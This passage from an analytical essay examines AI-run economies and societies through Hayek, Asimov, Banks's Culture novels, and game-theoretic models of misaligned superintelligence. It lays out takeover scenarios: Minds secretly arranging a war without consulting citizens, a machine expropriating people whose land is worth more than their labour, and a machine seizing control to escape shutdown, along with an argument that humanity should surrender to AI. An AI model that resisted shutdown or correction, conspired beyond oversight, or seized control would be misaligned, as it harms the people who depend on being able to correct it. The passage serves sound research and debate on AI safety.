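With 100 cafés and *α* still at a fifth, a headquarters that can follow only ten cafés needs coordination to multiply the value of effort by about 12. If AI lets it follow all 100, coordination needs to multiply that value by only about 1.2.

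Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in American retailing. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Across the sector, the four largest firms' share of sales has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that such trends may not continue as AI becomes more powerful.

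This evidence is more relevant to Hayek's argument than to Mises's. Walmart can plan what its shops will stock, but it can also look up what a lorry costs or what another company would pay for a warehouse. A planner that ran the whole economy would have no outside prices to consult, so it would have to work out for itself what everything was worth, perhaps by letting millions of software agents trade with each other in a much faster version of Lange's scheme.

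Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could also favour decentralisation. People at headquarters also have unwritten knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, and AI could make it available to a café owner who would rather be independent. He cites a field experiment on developing new products in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. He also doubts that a model of firms can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. Goldfarb's argument depends on many people having access to powerful AI, which he acknowledges would also make cyberattacks and advanced weapons more widely available. Decentralisation would therefore give more people the means to prey on others.

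Some enthusiasts expect AI to make central planning work. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* quotes Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, who predicted in 2016 that planned economies would grow because data might reveal the market's invisible hand. It also quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that an AI could embody the knowledge and preferences of many or even all humans. But people often don't know what they want until they have tried it, and an inventor's idea isn't in anyone's data before she has it. People may also lie. If houses by the bay are free, everyone who wants one has a reason to claim they need it desperately. A good machine planner would probably have to let people experiment and make them give up something they value in exchange for the scarcest goods, so it might end up running something much like a market.

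The planner doesn't have to be very good, however, if its society is rich enough. Suppose the machines could produce a thousand times what people need to live well. A planner that wasted half of this would still leave everyone with 500 times that amount. Hayek's argument is mainly about efficiency, so it matters less under abundance than it did in 1945. Inefficiency would still be dangerous if a better-run neighboring rival was growing faster.

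A planner with enough information may still use it badly. The economist Daron Acemoglu makes this objection in his 2023 essay *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, citing the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argues that Stalin had enough information to feed them but used it to extract as much grain as he could. Better computers would presumably have helped Stalin extract more grain.

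Hayek's objection also applies to Asimov's Machines, because they use the same knowledge to plan the economy and to get rid of their opponents. If he was right that no planner could know so much about local circumstances, the Machines couldn't have arranged Villafranca's downfall without spies and police, whom people could see and resist. If AI makes that knowledge available to a single planner, the planner becomes both more efficient and harder to remove.

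### One planner as a target

A single planner has no other administrators to fight, so it avoids the waste described in the guns-and-butter model. Asimov's four Machines avoid it too, because they share one goal and there is no risk that one of them will strike first.

The disadvantage of a single planner is that an attacker needs to capture only one machine. If any given administrator has a 1% chance of being captured each year, a society with one planner has a 63% chance of losing it to capture within a century.

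Now suppose that five equal administrators share the work, and that an attacker must hold three of them at once to take over. If their weaknesses are unrelated and the others always restore a captured machine within the year, the risk of a takeover falls to about 0.1% a century. But there is a 99% chance that at least one will be captured in that time. This is harmless if the other four can contain the captured machine, but if it could destroy them in a surprise attack, five administrators would be more dangerous than one.

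The calculation also assumes that the machines don't all share the same flaw. Asimov's Machines probably don't meet this assumption, since they run on the same principles and each relies on the others' results. Calvin points out to Byerley that an error in one would spread to the other three.

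## Many cooperating machines: the argument of Banks's Culture novels

Several machines that share authority are harder to capture than one, as long as they can contain any one that goes wrong. Banks's Culture is run this way. About thirty trillion people live in it, nearly all on ships or on Orbitals, ring-shaped habitats about three million kilometres across. An AI called a Mind runs each large ship and most Orbitals, and no Mind commands the others. By the time of the novels, this arrangement has lasted about nine thousand years.

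Banks explained how the Culture works in his essay "A Few Notes on the Culture", which the novelist Ken MacLeod posted online for him in August 1994. In the essay, it is easy to confuse what follows from the Culture's institutions with what is true only because Banks wrote it that way.

### Order without laws

Banks writes that the Culture has manners instead of laws. People who behave badly are snubbed, left out of parties, and may find sarcastic anonymous articles about themselves on the information network. A murderer is offered treatment and assigned a "slap-drone", a robot that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again. People who are violent but haven't killed anyone get something milder. Joseph Heath, in *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), points out that this leaves nothing for a criminal justice system to do, and so removes one of the main reasons for having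 a state.

Slap-drones would require few resources even in a society of this size. If one person in a billion committed murder each year, the Culture would have 30,000 new murderers a year. If each lived for another 200 years, six million drones could watch them all, or one drone for every five million people.

A slap-drone, however, arrives only after the first murder. That might be tolerable when a murderer kills one person, but it would be a disaster if he could destroy an Orbital, which may hold fifty billion people. The Culture therefore has to keep its most powerful weapons away from people who might misuse them. It does this by giving the weapons minds of their own, so a would-be tyrant would have to win over the weapons as well as an army. *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism* (Damnjanović, 2023) quotes a conversation from *The Player of Games* (1988) in which a foreign official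 asks whether a citizen could get a fleet of warships. The hero, Gurgeh, replies that the ships are sentient and that anyone who tried to give one orders wouldn't get very far.

People who still want to be tyrants have several outlets. Whole Orbitals are devoted to games of conquest, and some of the virtual ones are so absorbing that players can forget the real world exists. A megalomaniac who wants real subjects can have a starship without an AI and go off to become god-emperor of some backward planet, but Contact, the organisation that deals with other civilisations, may follow him and stop him from harming anyone. He can also leave the Culture for good, but he then loses access to its technology, and Contact makes sure he doesn't start with too great an advantage over the locals in his new home.

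A few machines turn out badly too. They can choose to cooperate in their own redesign, accept a more limited role, or go into supervised exile. Banks's essay doesn't explain what happens to a machine that refuses all three, but according to *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (Boris the Brave, 2025), Minds in the novel *Excession* (1996) very occasionally go rogue, and the Culture destroys them.

Banks also describes ways in which the Culture could notice its own failings. Anyone can change sex in about a year, so if life were better for one sex, people would move to it and the imbalance would be obvious. Everyone can produce drugs in their glands at will, so if most people spent their time intoxicated, it would be clear that something was wrong with ordinary life. These signals would appear without anyone having to organise a protest or risk punishment, but someone would still have to act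 on them, and in the Culture that would mostly be the Minds.

### Who carries out the vote

Anyone in the Culture can propose a ballot on anything at any time, and everyone the result would affect, human or machine, has one vote. A Hub (the AI at the centre of an Orbital) or another supervising machine then usually carries out the decision. Humans take turns as liaison officers, with little executive power. One of the few rules the Culture follows strictly is that the more someone wants power, the less access to it they should have.

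This rule would probably keep out some dangerous people, although the cleverest would learn to look reluctant. It doesn't restrain the Minds. A Hub runs its Orbital's transport, factories, maintenance and communications indefinitely, and no one is required to check how much it enjoys the job. If it ignored a vote, the voters would have no obvious way to make it comply. Banks partly admits this when he writes that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" if passengers suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

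On the largest matters, voters may not even know there is anything to decide. Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* quotes David Pattie's observation that the humans in *Excession* are secondary to a plot that the Minds carry on without consulting them. Rumpala's *Artificial intelligences and political organization* (2012) compares the novels with various kinds of anarchist thought and concludes that Banks raises questions that go beyond all of them. Anarchists have views on police and landlords, but they have had little reason to consider a machine that gives no orders, supplies the air and is far cleverer than anyone who might argue with it.

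So Minds have to keep each other in order, and often advice is enough. When the ship *Fate Amenable to Change* discovers a mysterious object in *Excession*, other Minds tell it very forcefully not to investigate further. It could disobey, but in practice it defers to those who know better. Banks calls this arrangement collective responsibility, "also known as sharing the blame".

Disapproval has less effect on a Mind that doesn't care what the others think. The *Grey Area*, another ship in the same novel, reads people's minds without their consent, which the Culture regards as disgusting, and uses what it learns to hunt down and kill the perpetrators of atrocities. It keeps doing this even though the other ships shun it.

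The last resort against a misaligned Mind, one whose goals differ from what its designers intended, is force. Boris the Brave suspects that such Minds mostly behave because they expect to lose a fight with the rest. Suppose there are 1,000 equally strong Minds, and the chance of winning a war follows the formula that economists use in the guns-and-butter model. A lone rebel has a 0.1% chance of winning if the decisiveness *m* is 1, and far less if *m* is 3. A faction of 400 has a 40% chance if *m* is 1, and still has a 23% chance if *m* is 3. Having many Minds is therefore a strong defence against a lone rebel but a much weaker one against a large faction.

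### Ships that each carry a whole civilisation

The Culture's largest ships, the General Systems Vehicles, are several kilometres long and home to millions of people. Each holds all of the Culture's knowledge and can make anything the Culture can make. Banks compares them to pieces of a hologram, because every piece contains the whole picture.

This makes the Culture extremely hard to destroy. Suppose it had 1,000 of these ships, and an enemy had a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If a single survivor and each of its copies could build another copy every ten years, the Culture would have more than 1,000 ships again after a century. By contrast, losing even one of Asimov's four regional Machines would be a catastrophe.

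Copies don't protect against a flaw they all share, and they make it easier to leave the Culture. A province that breaks away from a country on Earth usually loses access to factories, universities or ports it needs, whereas a General Systems Vehicle that leaves takes a complete civilisation with it.

Banks imagined a large departure of this kind. Before the Culture's war with the Idirans, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority, the Peace faction, declared itself neutral, and much of it never rejoined because the majority wouldn't renounce the future use of force. Millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals still belong to it. The Minds' disagreement has lasted a very long time, yet the majority doesn't punish the neutrals for staying out of a terrible war, and the neutrals don't use their ships against the majority. The Culture's institutions make leaving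 easy, but they don't explain why the two sides treat each other so decently.

### The war with the Idirans

*Consider Phlebas* (1987), the first of the novels, takes place during that war. The Idirans, who rule a religious empire, believe they have a duty to bring other species under the eye of their God. They assume that a people devoted to pleasure won't fight for long.

Heath quotes the novel's account of how the Culture survived. At first it mostly retreated while it switched its factories to war production and built a fleet. It had almost the entire galaxy to hide in, and it could move its Orbitals or evacuate and abandon them. The Idirans had to take planets, hold frontiers and, above all, protect their home world.

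The Culture is so spread out and mobile that almost no surprise attack could destroy its ability to retaliate. It can therefore keep a small fleet in peacetime if it can outproduce an enemy later. Suppose the attacker has 100 warships and adds 10 a year, while the defender has none, needs three years to convert its factories, and then adds 50 a year. If neither side loses any ships, the fleets are equal after six and a quarter years. The defender's survival depends on staying out of reach until then.

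This protects the civilisation much better than it protects the people in it. Heath puts the war's toll at 851.4 billion casualties and more than 91 million ships. Alan Jacobs, in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* in The New Atlantis, adds fifty-three planets and half a dozen stars. The casualties on both sides together equal about 3% of the Culture's population.

The strategy also depends on fictional technology, namely ships that travel faster than light and habitats that can move between stars. A machine-run society on a single planet would have nowhere to retreat to, and its data centres and power stations would be as easy to find as the Idirans' home world. Banks thought life in space would favour independence more generally, but the war is weak evidence for that because he decided who won.

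### The conspiracy in *Excession*

The enemy in *Excession* is the Affront, a cruel and warlike species much weaker than the Culture. The Culture could defeat them, but it has no excuse to start a war. Then a mysterious object appears, apparently made by a civilisation far more advanced than any the Culture has met.

Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, describe two camps of Minds, one that wants to approach the object with curiosity and another that wants to use it as bait for the Affront. The plotters let the Affront capture a store of Culture warships, which encourages them to go to war and gives the Culture an excuse to fight them. The Affront do so. The object defends itself when fighting breaks out around it, then leaves. In the epilogue, the reader learns that it had been judging whether the local civilisations were ready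 for contact with something greater, and that they had failed.

A few Minds, acting from what they considered good motives, secretly arranged a war without giving trillions of citizens a vote. Nobody had captured these Minds. Dividing power among many machines is supposed to prevent such conspiracies, since each machine can watch the others. But the machines can also talk privately, and much faster than humans could follow, so a conspiracy may be easier for them to organise than for officials in a human government.

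A defender of the plotters could reply that the Affront torture other creatures for fun, and that a short war might spare an enormous number of victims. That may be true, but this defence depends on the plotters being right about the Affront, the object and each other, and they were wrong about the object.

### Contact and Special Circumstances

Contact studies other civilisations and interferes with them when it thinks it can do good. Its most secretive branch, Special Circumstances, does the work the Culture would rather not discuss, including sabotage and assassination. In *The Player of Games* it sends Gurgeh to the Empire of Azad, which awards its highest offices, including the throne, to the winners of a complicated game. Gurgeh outplays the emperor, the emperor dies, and the empire collapses without an invasion.

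These interventions remove some threats before they become serious, but they can also create enemies. In the backstory of *Look to Windward* (2000), Contact secretly encourages a movement against the caste system of a species called the Chelgrians. A civil war follows and billions die. The Culture has to confess what it did, and some of the survivors want revenge.

Jacobs asks why the Minds didn't foresee this. He suggests they are good at managing people who grew up with their language and drugs, but much worse at predicting anyone else. Minds designed the Culture's language, Marain, to shape how its speakers think, and in *The Player of Games* a drone notices that Gurgeh's character changes when he stops speaking it. If Jacobs is right, the calm inside the Culture is little evidence of how well Minds could handle a hostile neighbour.

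Boucher and McAvan object to Special Circumstances on principle. They compare it to the "state of exception" of Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who held that the sovereign is whoever can decide that the normal rules no longer apply. The Culture is open, tolerant and peaceful, but in an emergency a secret elite may be none of these. Their criticism also bears on stability, because citizens can't easily vote on operations they don't know about, and any Mind that wanted to seize power could use the secrecy and the ready-made excuse of an emergency.

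In *Use of Weapons* (1990), Diziet Sma of Special Circumstances defends the Culture's interventions to a new recruit. She says her colleagues think they are right but can never be certain. When he remarks that some people might call this an excuse for bad behaviour, she agrees that it may be, but says that at least they feel the need for one. Heath adds that most readers find non-intervention hard to accept. A powerful civilisation that could quietly prevent a fascist dictatorship from winning on some primitive world would also be making a choice if it stood by.

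Sma's answer shows a conscience, which is some safeguard, but other people can't enforce a conscience as they can a rule. Boucher and McAvan don't think Banks simply endorsed Special Circumstances. They read the novels as ironic and mostly blame the technology billionaires who admire the books but, in their view, miss the irony.

### Heath's account of why the Culture wins

Heath thinks the Culture's greatest strength is that its way of life is contagious. He argues that in the past a society's values had to be useful. People under constant military threat admired warriors, and industrial societies prized punctuality. Societies whose values supported good institutions became rich or powerful, and others imitated them or had to submit. Roman culture spread because it sustained a great empire, and Han culture spread through China along with an effective bureaucracy.

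Over the past century, nearly every country has accepted the need for a market economy and a bureaucratic state. American, Japanese and European cultures all work well enough with these institutions, so none has much practical advantage over the others. These cultures now compete mainly on how well they spread.

A culture can spread without doing its members any good. Heath uses Richard Dawkins's idea of a meme, a piece of culture that passes from person to person much as genes pass from parent to child. A chain letter, for example, survives because enough of its readers send it on. Heath contrasts Confucianism, which helped to build stable states but seldom spread beyond them, with Christianity, which produced fewer stable states but spread through missionaries.

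In Banks's novels this process is complete. Machines have solved the practical problems, so the Culture's values no longer have to help anyone grow food or catch criminals. The way of life that humanoids find most attractive wins, and the Culture offers long life, freedom, good drugs and better sex. It also sends out missionaries through Contact. People who can do whatever they like have trouble finding a reason to do one thing instead of another, and Contact's good works give them one, though most of them take part only at second hand.

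Heath therefore sees Contact as the Culture's means of reproduction. He compares the Culture to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who forcibly absorb other species, except that the Culture's recruits are eager to join. He also thinks this explains why the Culture kept fighting the Idirans. Victory for either side would have destroyed the belief that gave the other's life a purpose, so the Culture was never going to give up.

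Heath concludes that the Culture exists only to reproduce itself. Banks contradicts this in his essay, where he writes that Contact tries not to turn other societies into miniature Cultures, and that the Culture generally doesn't encourage immigration because it looks too much like colonialism. But the novels are closer to Heath's view. A character in *Use of Weapons* suspects that the Culture wants every civilisation to be like it and to let machines run things, and Contact works to keep "carbon fascists", who think that only human experience matters, out of power on other worlds. Still, a society that spreads its values may have other purposes too. One reader replied that Heath's comparison of the Culture with the Borg would fit any society, since all societies try to reproduce themselves.

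Even if the Culture is as contagious as Heath believes, that explains its growth better than its stability. Heath himself thinks Christianity spread very well without being especially good at producing stable states. The Culture can hold values that serve no practical purpose because the Minds do the practical work.

Contagion did not defeat the Idirans either. High morale kept the Culture in the war, but without warships it would still have lost. A society's values are free of practical constraints only while nobody attacks it. Boucher and McAvan report that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has called the Culture's values "a winning strategy". The Minds and their fleets always defend those values in the novels, so the novels can't show how the values would fare without that protection.

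### What Banks takes for granted

The votes, the slap-drones and the warships all depend on Minds that want to look after people. In Multitudes' *Le vaisseau alien de Iain M. Banks, une utopie radicale*, a sympathetic French critic attributes the Culture's survival over thousands of years to the immense benevolence of its AIs. Banks only partly argues for this benevolence. He thinks AIs would quite possibly agree to help the civilisation that created them, and that designers might be able to make this more likely. For nearly all of the Culture's history, AIs have designed other AIs to want to live, experience and understand things, and to enjoy their own thoughts. These aims don't include kindness, so a Mind with only these desires might find humans fascinating without caring about their welfare.

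Great intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness either, even in Banks's universe. Boris the Brave points out that the novels contain superintelligent machines from other civilisations that don't share the Culture's values. Something must have made the Culture's Minds different, but Banks says only that founding the Culture was much harder than its later calm would suggest, and that the story is too complicated to tell.

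The anarchist writer William Gillis, in Human Iterations' *A Few Notes On The Culture & Anarchism*, likes a good deal about the Culture. He agrees with Banks that violence becomes very hard to get away with when anyone can record and broadcast whatever happens in public. But he complains that the society depends on the Minds' built-in liking for humans, which they could presumably change. Banks gives reasons why they don't, but Gillis finds none of them entirely satisfying. He also thinks it strange that, among trillions of people with almost unlimited technology, hardly anyone tries to become a Mind. A citizen who became one would no longer have to trust the Minds' good nature.

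Banks's essay partly answers this complaint. The Culture has had long periods when people merged with machines or remade their bodies, and the novels are set at a time when fashion is more conservative. Some people still have their personalities copied into AIs when they die. But Banks doesn't claim that any of these people gain a Mind's power, and he writes that humans aboard a starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

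He also makes generous assumptions about the humans. Near the end of the essay he jokes that readers who can accept a species with no real greed, paranoia, stupidity, fanaticism or bigotry should wait until they hear about his physics. He describes the Culture as fundamentally rational, and suspects that our own species may therefore be unable to build anything like it. If so, social disapproval and a few slap-drones might not keep order among people like us.

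Boris the Brave thinks the Culture's citizens are too well behaved for this to be an accident. Gurgeh is considered eccentric in the Culture, yet he shares nearly all its values and would seem ordinary on Earth. Nobody raises an army of clones in isolation and indoctrinates it, though one might expect a few people to do so in such a large population. Boris the Brave concludes that the Minds control the population, probably by altering its genes. He also infers that the founding Minds' values are locked in, so that neither citizens nor younger Minds can change them. On this reading, the citizens are contented pets, and the Culture is stable because the Minds prevent anyone from wanting to overthrow it.

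Banks writes that nearly everyone in the Culture carries altered genes, but the changes he lists concern health, intelligence, pleasure and control over the body. He attributes small families to custom, and good behaviour largely to plenty and education. One reader, replying to Boris the Brave, cited a dispute in *Look to Windward* as a sign that the citizens aren't all alike. In it, two groups argue for centuries about a huge cable-car system, but the dispute is fairly tame and nobody involved threatens the Culture.

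A better reply is that clone armies may be missing from the novels only because Banks didn't want to write about them. Boris the Brave rules this out in advance by treating everything in the books as fact about a real place and ignoring the needs of the story. The argument is enjoyable, but their absence from the novels is poor evidence of a secret policy, and equally poor evidence that a real society of this kind would have no clone armies to deal with.

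## Whether ruling machines would prey on the people they govern

The Culture's people are safe because the Minds are fond of them. But a ruler that cares nothing for its subjects may still spare them if it lives off what they produce. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of government on this idea in 1993. In his theory, a roving bandit takes everything he finds, because anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. Olson's "stationary bandit" settles in one place, keeps the others out and robs the same people every year. He does better to take only part of the harvest, so that they have a reason to plant again. One of Olson's examples was Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who used his army to suppress thieves and whose subjects apparently preferred him to the roving bands.

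In 1996 Olson and Martin McGuire worked out how much such a ruler would take. Suppose people would produce 100 units of goods a year if nobody taxed them, and one unit less for every percentage point of tax. A tax of 10% or 90% brings in 9 units, while a tax of 50% brings in 25, the most possible, so the ruler settles on 50%. He will also build a road that costs him 1 unit if it raises output by more than 2, because he gets half of the increase. Olson called this an encompassing interest, meaning that the ruler's share of his society's output is so large that he can't harm the society without harming himself.

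The bandit's subjects keep only 25 of the 100 units they could have had. If he expects to lose power next year, he has no reason to hold back and will behave like a roving bandit.

### Thompson's four cases

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this reasoning to a misaligned superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and seeks something people own, such as zinc. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and stealing is cheaper.

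In the mildest case, a government can still punish the machine, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The machine will trade if it expects to be punished for stealing, but it will expect that only if punishing it would harm people less than putting up with the theft. If punishment would do people 5 units of harm, they would punish a theft that does 8 units but let one that does 3 go. Thompson accepts this, since societies tolerate some crime today for the same reason. But a patient machine could commit the smaller theft again and again. People might then want to punish small thefts at a loss to build a reputation for toughness. The model leaves this out because the two sides meet only once. In a society run by machines, people would also need some of the machines to carry out the punishment.

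Thompson next supposes that the machine is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. People can't resist it, but they can leave and take some of their zinc production with them. The machines then compete for people by stealing less from them, in what Thompson calls a "market for theft". This works only if the machines don't collude and at least one rival would take less, perhaps because it needs less zinc. People also have to be able to take their livelihood with them, which would be easy on one of Banks's ships but not for farmers, who depend on their land.

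In the third case there is nowhere to go, because one machine rules everyone. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything now, *T* the tax it could collect every year instead, and *s* its yearly income after it has ruined people and they have stopped producing much. If *δ* is the machine's discount factor, taxing for ever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), and taking everything is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). Taxing is at least as good when

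*T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The same condition applies when people can leave, with *s* as the machine's income after they have gone.

Suppose *S* is 10, *T* is 4 and *s* is 1. The machine taxes people if the discount factor *δ* is at least 6/9, or about 0.67. When *δ* is 0.9, taxing is worth 40 to the machine and taking everything is worth 19, so it taxes. When *δ* is 0.5, taxing is worth 8 and taking everything is worth 11, so it takes everything and ruins the people it governs.

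Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But it may still expect to lose power, which would make it more dangerous to the people it governs than a secure ruler. If it values next year's income at 95% of this year's but sees a 40% chance that a rival will replace it before then, its effective discount factor is 0.57, and it takes everything.

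Even a patient machine could be a terrible ruler. Thompson says it might enslave people, and would then give them food, healthcare and education as long as these raised their output. By the same reasoning, it would have little reason to provide for anyone too old or ill to work. It might also commit to a fixed tax, because people who trust that the tax won't rise will produce more.

Thompson's last case is a machine that meets people only once and has no stake in their future. It takes any surplus they produce, so each person has reason to produce only enough to live on, and nobody needs to organise a strike. If the machine wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Suppose a deal is worth 4 to the machine on delivery, and it could earn 2 by ignoring people and doing something else. It pays in advance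 if it values later delivery at least half as much as immediate delivery. People then deliver, because otherwise it would take what little they have.

The machine in this last case can trade, steal or leave, but it can't threaten people. If it could threaten to burn down people's houses unless they made zinc, it wouldn't need to pay them in advance.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a machine that nobody can punish or escape and that is also impatient. If the model is right, catastrophe is harder to bring about than many people think.

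### When people are worth less than their land

The model assumes that ruining people leaves the machine poorer, so *T* is greater than *s*. This assumption is reasonable for a bandit, who can't grow much himself, but a superintelligence may be able to use the land and energy better than the people it took them from.

Suppose that after clearing away farms and houses, the machine can earn 5 a year from its own solar panels and factories. With *S* still at 10 and *T* at 4, the condition becomes 5*δ* ≥ 6, which is impossible because it requires a discount factor of 1.2 and no discount factor can exceed 1. Whenever *s* is greater than *T*, no amount of patience protects people. Patience makes things worse for them, because the machine's gain from taking everything instead of taxing rises from 15 at a discount factor of 0.9 to 105 at 0.99.

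Thompson's reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can spend an hour producing either 100 kilograms of zinc or an engineering design that it values as much as 10,000 kilograms. A person can make one kilogram in an hour. For each kilogram of zinc the machine makes, it gives up design work that it values as much as 100 kilograms, so it would rather trade with people for zinc if it can give up less that way. Peter Salib, a law professor who has written about conflict between humans and AIs, gives the example of an AI that wants only to find prime numbers and is short of chips. It could use a chip to steer a robot that maintains its servers, but it might prefer to use the chip to find primes and have people do the maintenance, perhaps in exchange for a vaccine that takes almost no resources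 to make.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people's work is worth more than the resources they use. Suppose the land that feeds and houses one person brings the machine 5 units of value a year through that person's work, but would bring it 50 if covered with solar panels that powered robots. The machine would gain by taking the land, even though the person still has a comparative advantage in something. Horses could still pull loads after tractors arrived, but most farmers stopped keeping them because the horses' work no longer covered the cost of their feed. A machine that is short of workers can also build more robots, including simple ones for dull jobs.

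Salib admits that people might be doomed if covering the whole Earth with solar panels were by far the cheapest way for machines to get more energy, though they might be fine if generating it in space cost nearly the same. Much could therefore depend on which resource the machines run short of, and nobody knows that yet.

Abundance makes the problem worse. Olson's bandit spares the farmers because he can tax what they grow, but in a society of abundance machines do the work, so people have little to tax and can't gain leverage by refusing to work. Human rulers with enough obedient machines would need their subjects just as little. Thompson suggests that people might still bargain with an indifferent machine to do less damage, for example by polluting less, but they would have to offer something it wanted.

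### Rights for machines

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider an earlier period, when AIs have some chance of escaping human control but can't be sure of winning a war against humans. They argue that present law pushes both sides towards war. An AI system is its owner's property, and an owner whose system shares 40% of the owner's goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80%. A system that expects its owner to shut it down or reprogram it has a reason to resist, and resistance gives people a stronger reason to shut it down.

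They model this as a game in which humanity and the AIs each choose once, at the same time, whether to attack or ignore the other. The first number is the payoff to humans and the second is the payoff to AIs.

| | AIs ignore humans | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore AIs** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between North and South, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each.

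Threatening to punish AIs for bad behaviour wouldn't help much, because they already expect people to switch them off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that giving AIs a right not to be shut down without good reason would be enough. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew more powerful, and such a right mostly makes one side better off at the other's expense. In the table, shifting value between the sides can't secure peace, because each needs at least 5,000 from peace to prefer it to a surprise attack, and peace is worth only 6,000 in total.

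Salib and Goldstein therefore want to make peace more valuable. They would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them, as corporations already can. The contracts they have in mind are billions of ordinary deals, in which people might, say, supply computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each deal leaves both parties a little better off, and they can expect many more as long as neither destroys the other. A contract in which both sides promised not to destroy each other would be useless, since after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. The other rights support the ordinary deals, because wages would be worth little to an AI if its former owner could take them back.

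Suppose trade is worth 200 a year to each side and both have a discount factor of 0.9. That trade is worth 2,000 today, which raises the payoff from peace to 5,000 each. If trade is worth more than that, a side does worse by attacking a peaceful partner than by staying at peace. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Economists call this an assurance game. Both peace and war are equilibria, and each side will choose peace only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

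A 2025 extension of the game reaches a similar result by changing how much the machine depends on people.

| What the machine needs from people | Its payoff from peace | Its payoff from attacking peaceful people | Can peace be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular, as in Salib and Goldstein | 3,000 | 5,000 | No |
| Control of power stations and data centres | 3,500 | 4,000 | No |
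| Repairs, mining and the building of data centres | 4,000 | 3,000 | Yes |

In the most dependent version, people would get 2,000 from launching a surprise attack, and a war would leave each side with 500. Peace can survive a good deal of suspicion in this version, because people do better to keep it unless they think the machine is more than 80% likely to attack, and the machine does better to keep it unless it thinks people are more than 67% likely to attack.

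Peace can't survive once the dependence ends. The same extension considers an AI and the laboratory that built it. While the AI needs the laboratory's chips and engineers, betrayal brings it 1,500 and peace brings it 4,000. Once it can maintain itself and find other partners, betrayal brings 5,000 and peace is no longer an equilibrium. Machines that do all of a society's repairs, mining and building would depend on people even less, so the dependence that makes peace possible may disappear as abundance arrives.

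Salib and Goldstein accept that the most powerful systems might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. But they expect comparative advantage to keep trade worthwhile for longer than many people think, even with some superintelligent machines. Their proposal seems more useful for getting safely through the years before machines take over production than for governing the society that follows. It also requires people to restrain themselves, because a parliament could confiscate the AIs' savings once these became large enough to be tempting, and the AIs would have good reason to worry about this in advance. Thompson's condition therefore applies to people too, since they would be the bandits in this case.

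### The danger of an off switch

A machine with no use for people's land might still attack them because they could shut it down. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a machine that earns one unit of reward per period until people shut it down, which happens with probability *p* in each period. The machine can instead seize control at a one-off loss of *C* units of reward, after which nobody can shut it down. With a discount factor of *δ*, cooperating forever is worth 1/(1 − *δ*(1 − *p*)), and seizing control is worth *δ*/(1 − *δ*) − *C*, because the machine earns nothing in the period when it attacks.

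With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown in each period, cooperation is worth about 50 periods of reward to the machine, and seizing control is worth 99 minus any losses from the attack. The machine attacks unless those losses would exceed about 49 periods of reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, it wouldn't attack even if the attack caused no losses and the chance of shutdown were 50%.

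A more patient machine is less dangerous to people in Thompson's model but more dangerous in Saklakov's. This is because Thompson's machine gets its income from people, whereas Saklakov's gets nothing from them and risks being switched off. A real machine might both profit from people and risk being switched off by them. Suppose it would lose nothing by attacking except a profitable trade with people. At a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown, trade would have to raise the machine's income by about 97% to keep it peaceful. If people could reduce the risk to 0.1%, an increase of about 9% would be enough, so trade works much better when people also reassure the machine about shutdown.

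Saklakov's model exaggerates the temptation to attack because it assumes that an attack always succeeds. It also implies, oddly, that a machine gains nothing by attacking people who cannot shut it down, because it is already safe. On this view, people are in most danger while they can still threaten the machines but might lose a war with them, and they might be safer once they were powerless. But they would then have no defence against a machine that wanted their land.

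The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig drew a similar conclusion in 2025. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) describes his argument that humans and an advanced AI might each be able to destroy the other, and might go to war even if both meant well. He treats this as an assurance game and argues that humanity should surrender first if there is a reasonable chance that the AI is cooperative. For example, if living under a cooperative machine is worth 4,000 to people, living under a hostile one is worth nothing, and a war is worth 1,000, then surrender is better than war when the machine is more than 25% likely to be cooperative.

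A society that lets machines run both production and enforcement has already more or less surrendered to them. If Totschnig is right, surrendering may have been sensible, but that depends entirely on how likely the machines are to be kind, and surrendering gives hostile machines no reason to become kinder.

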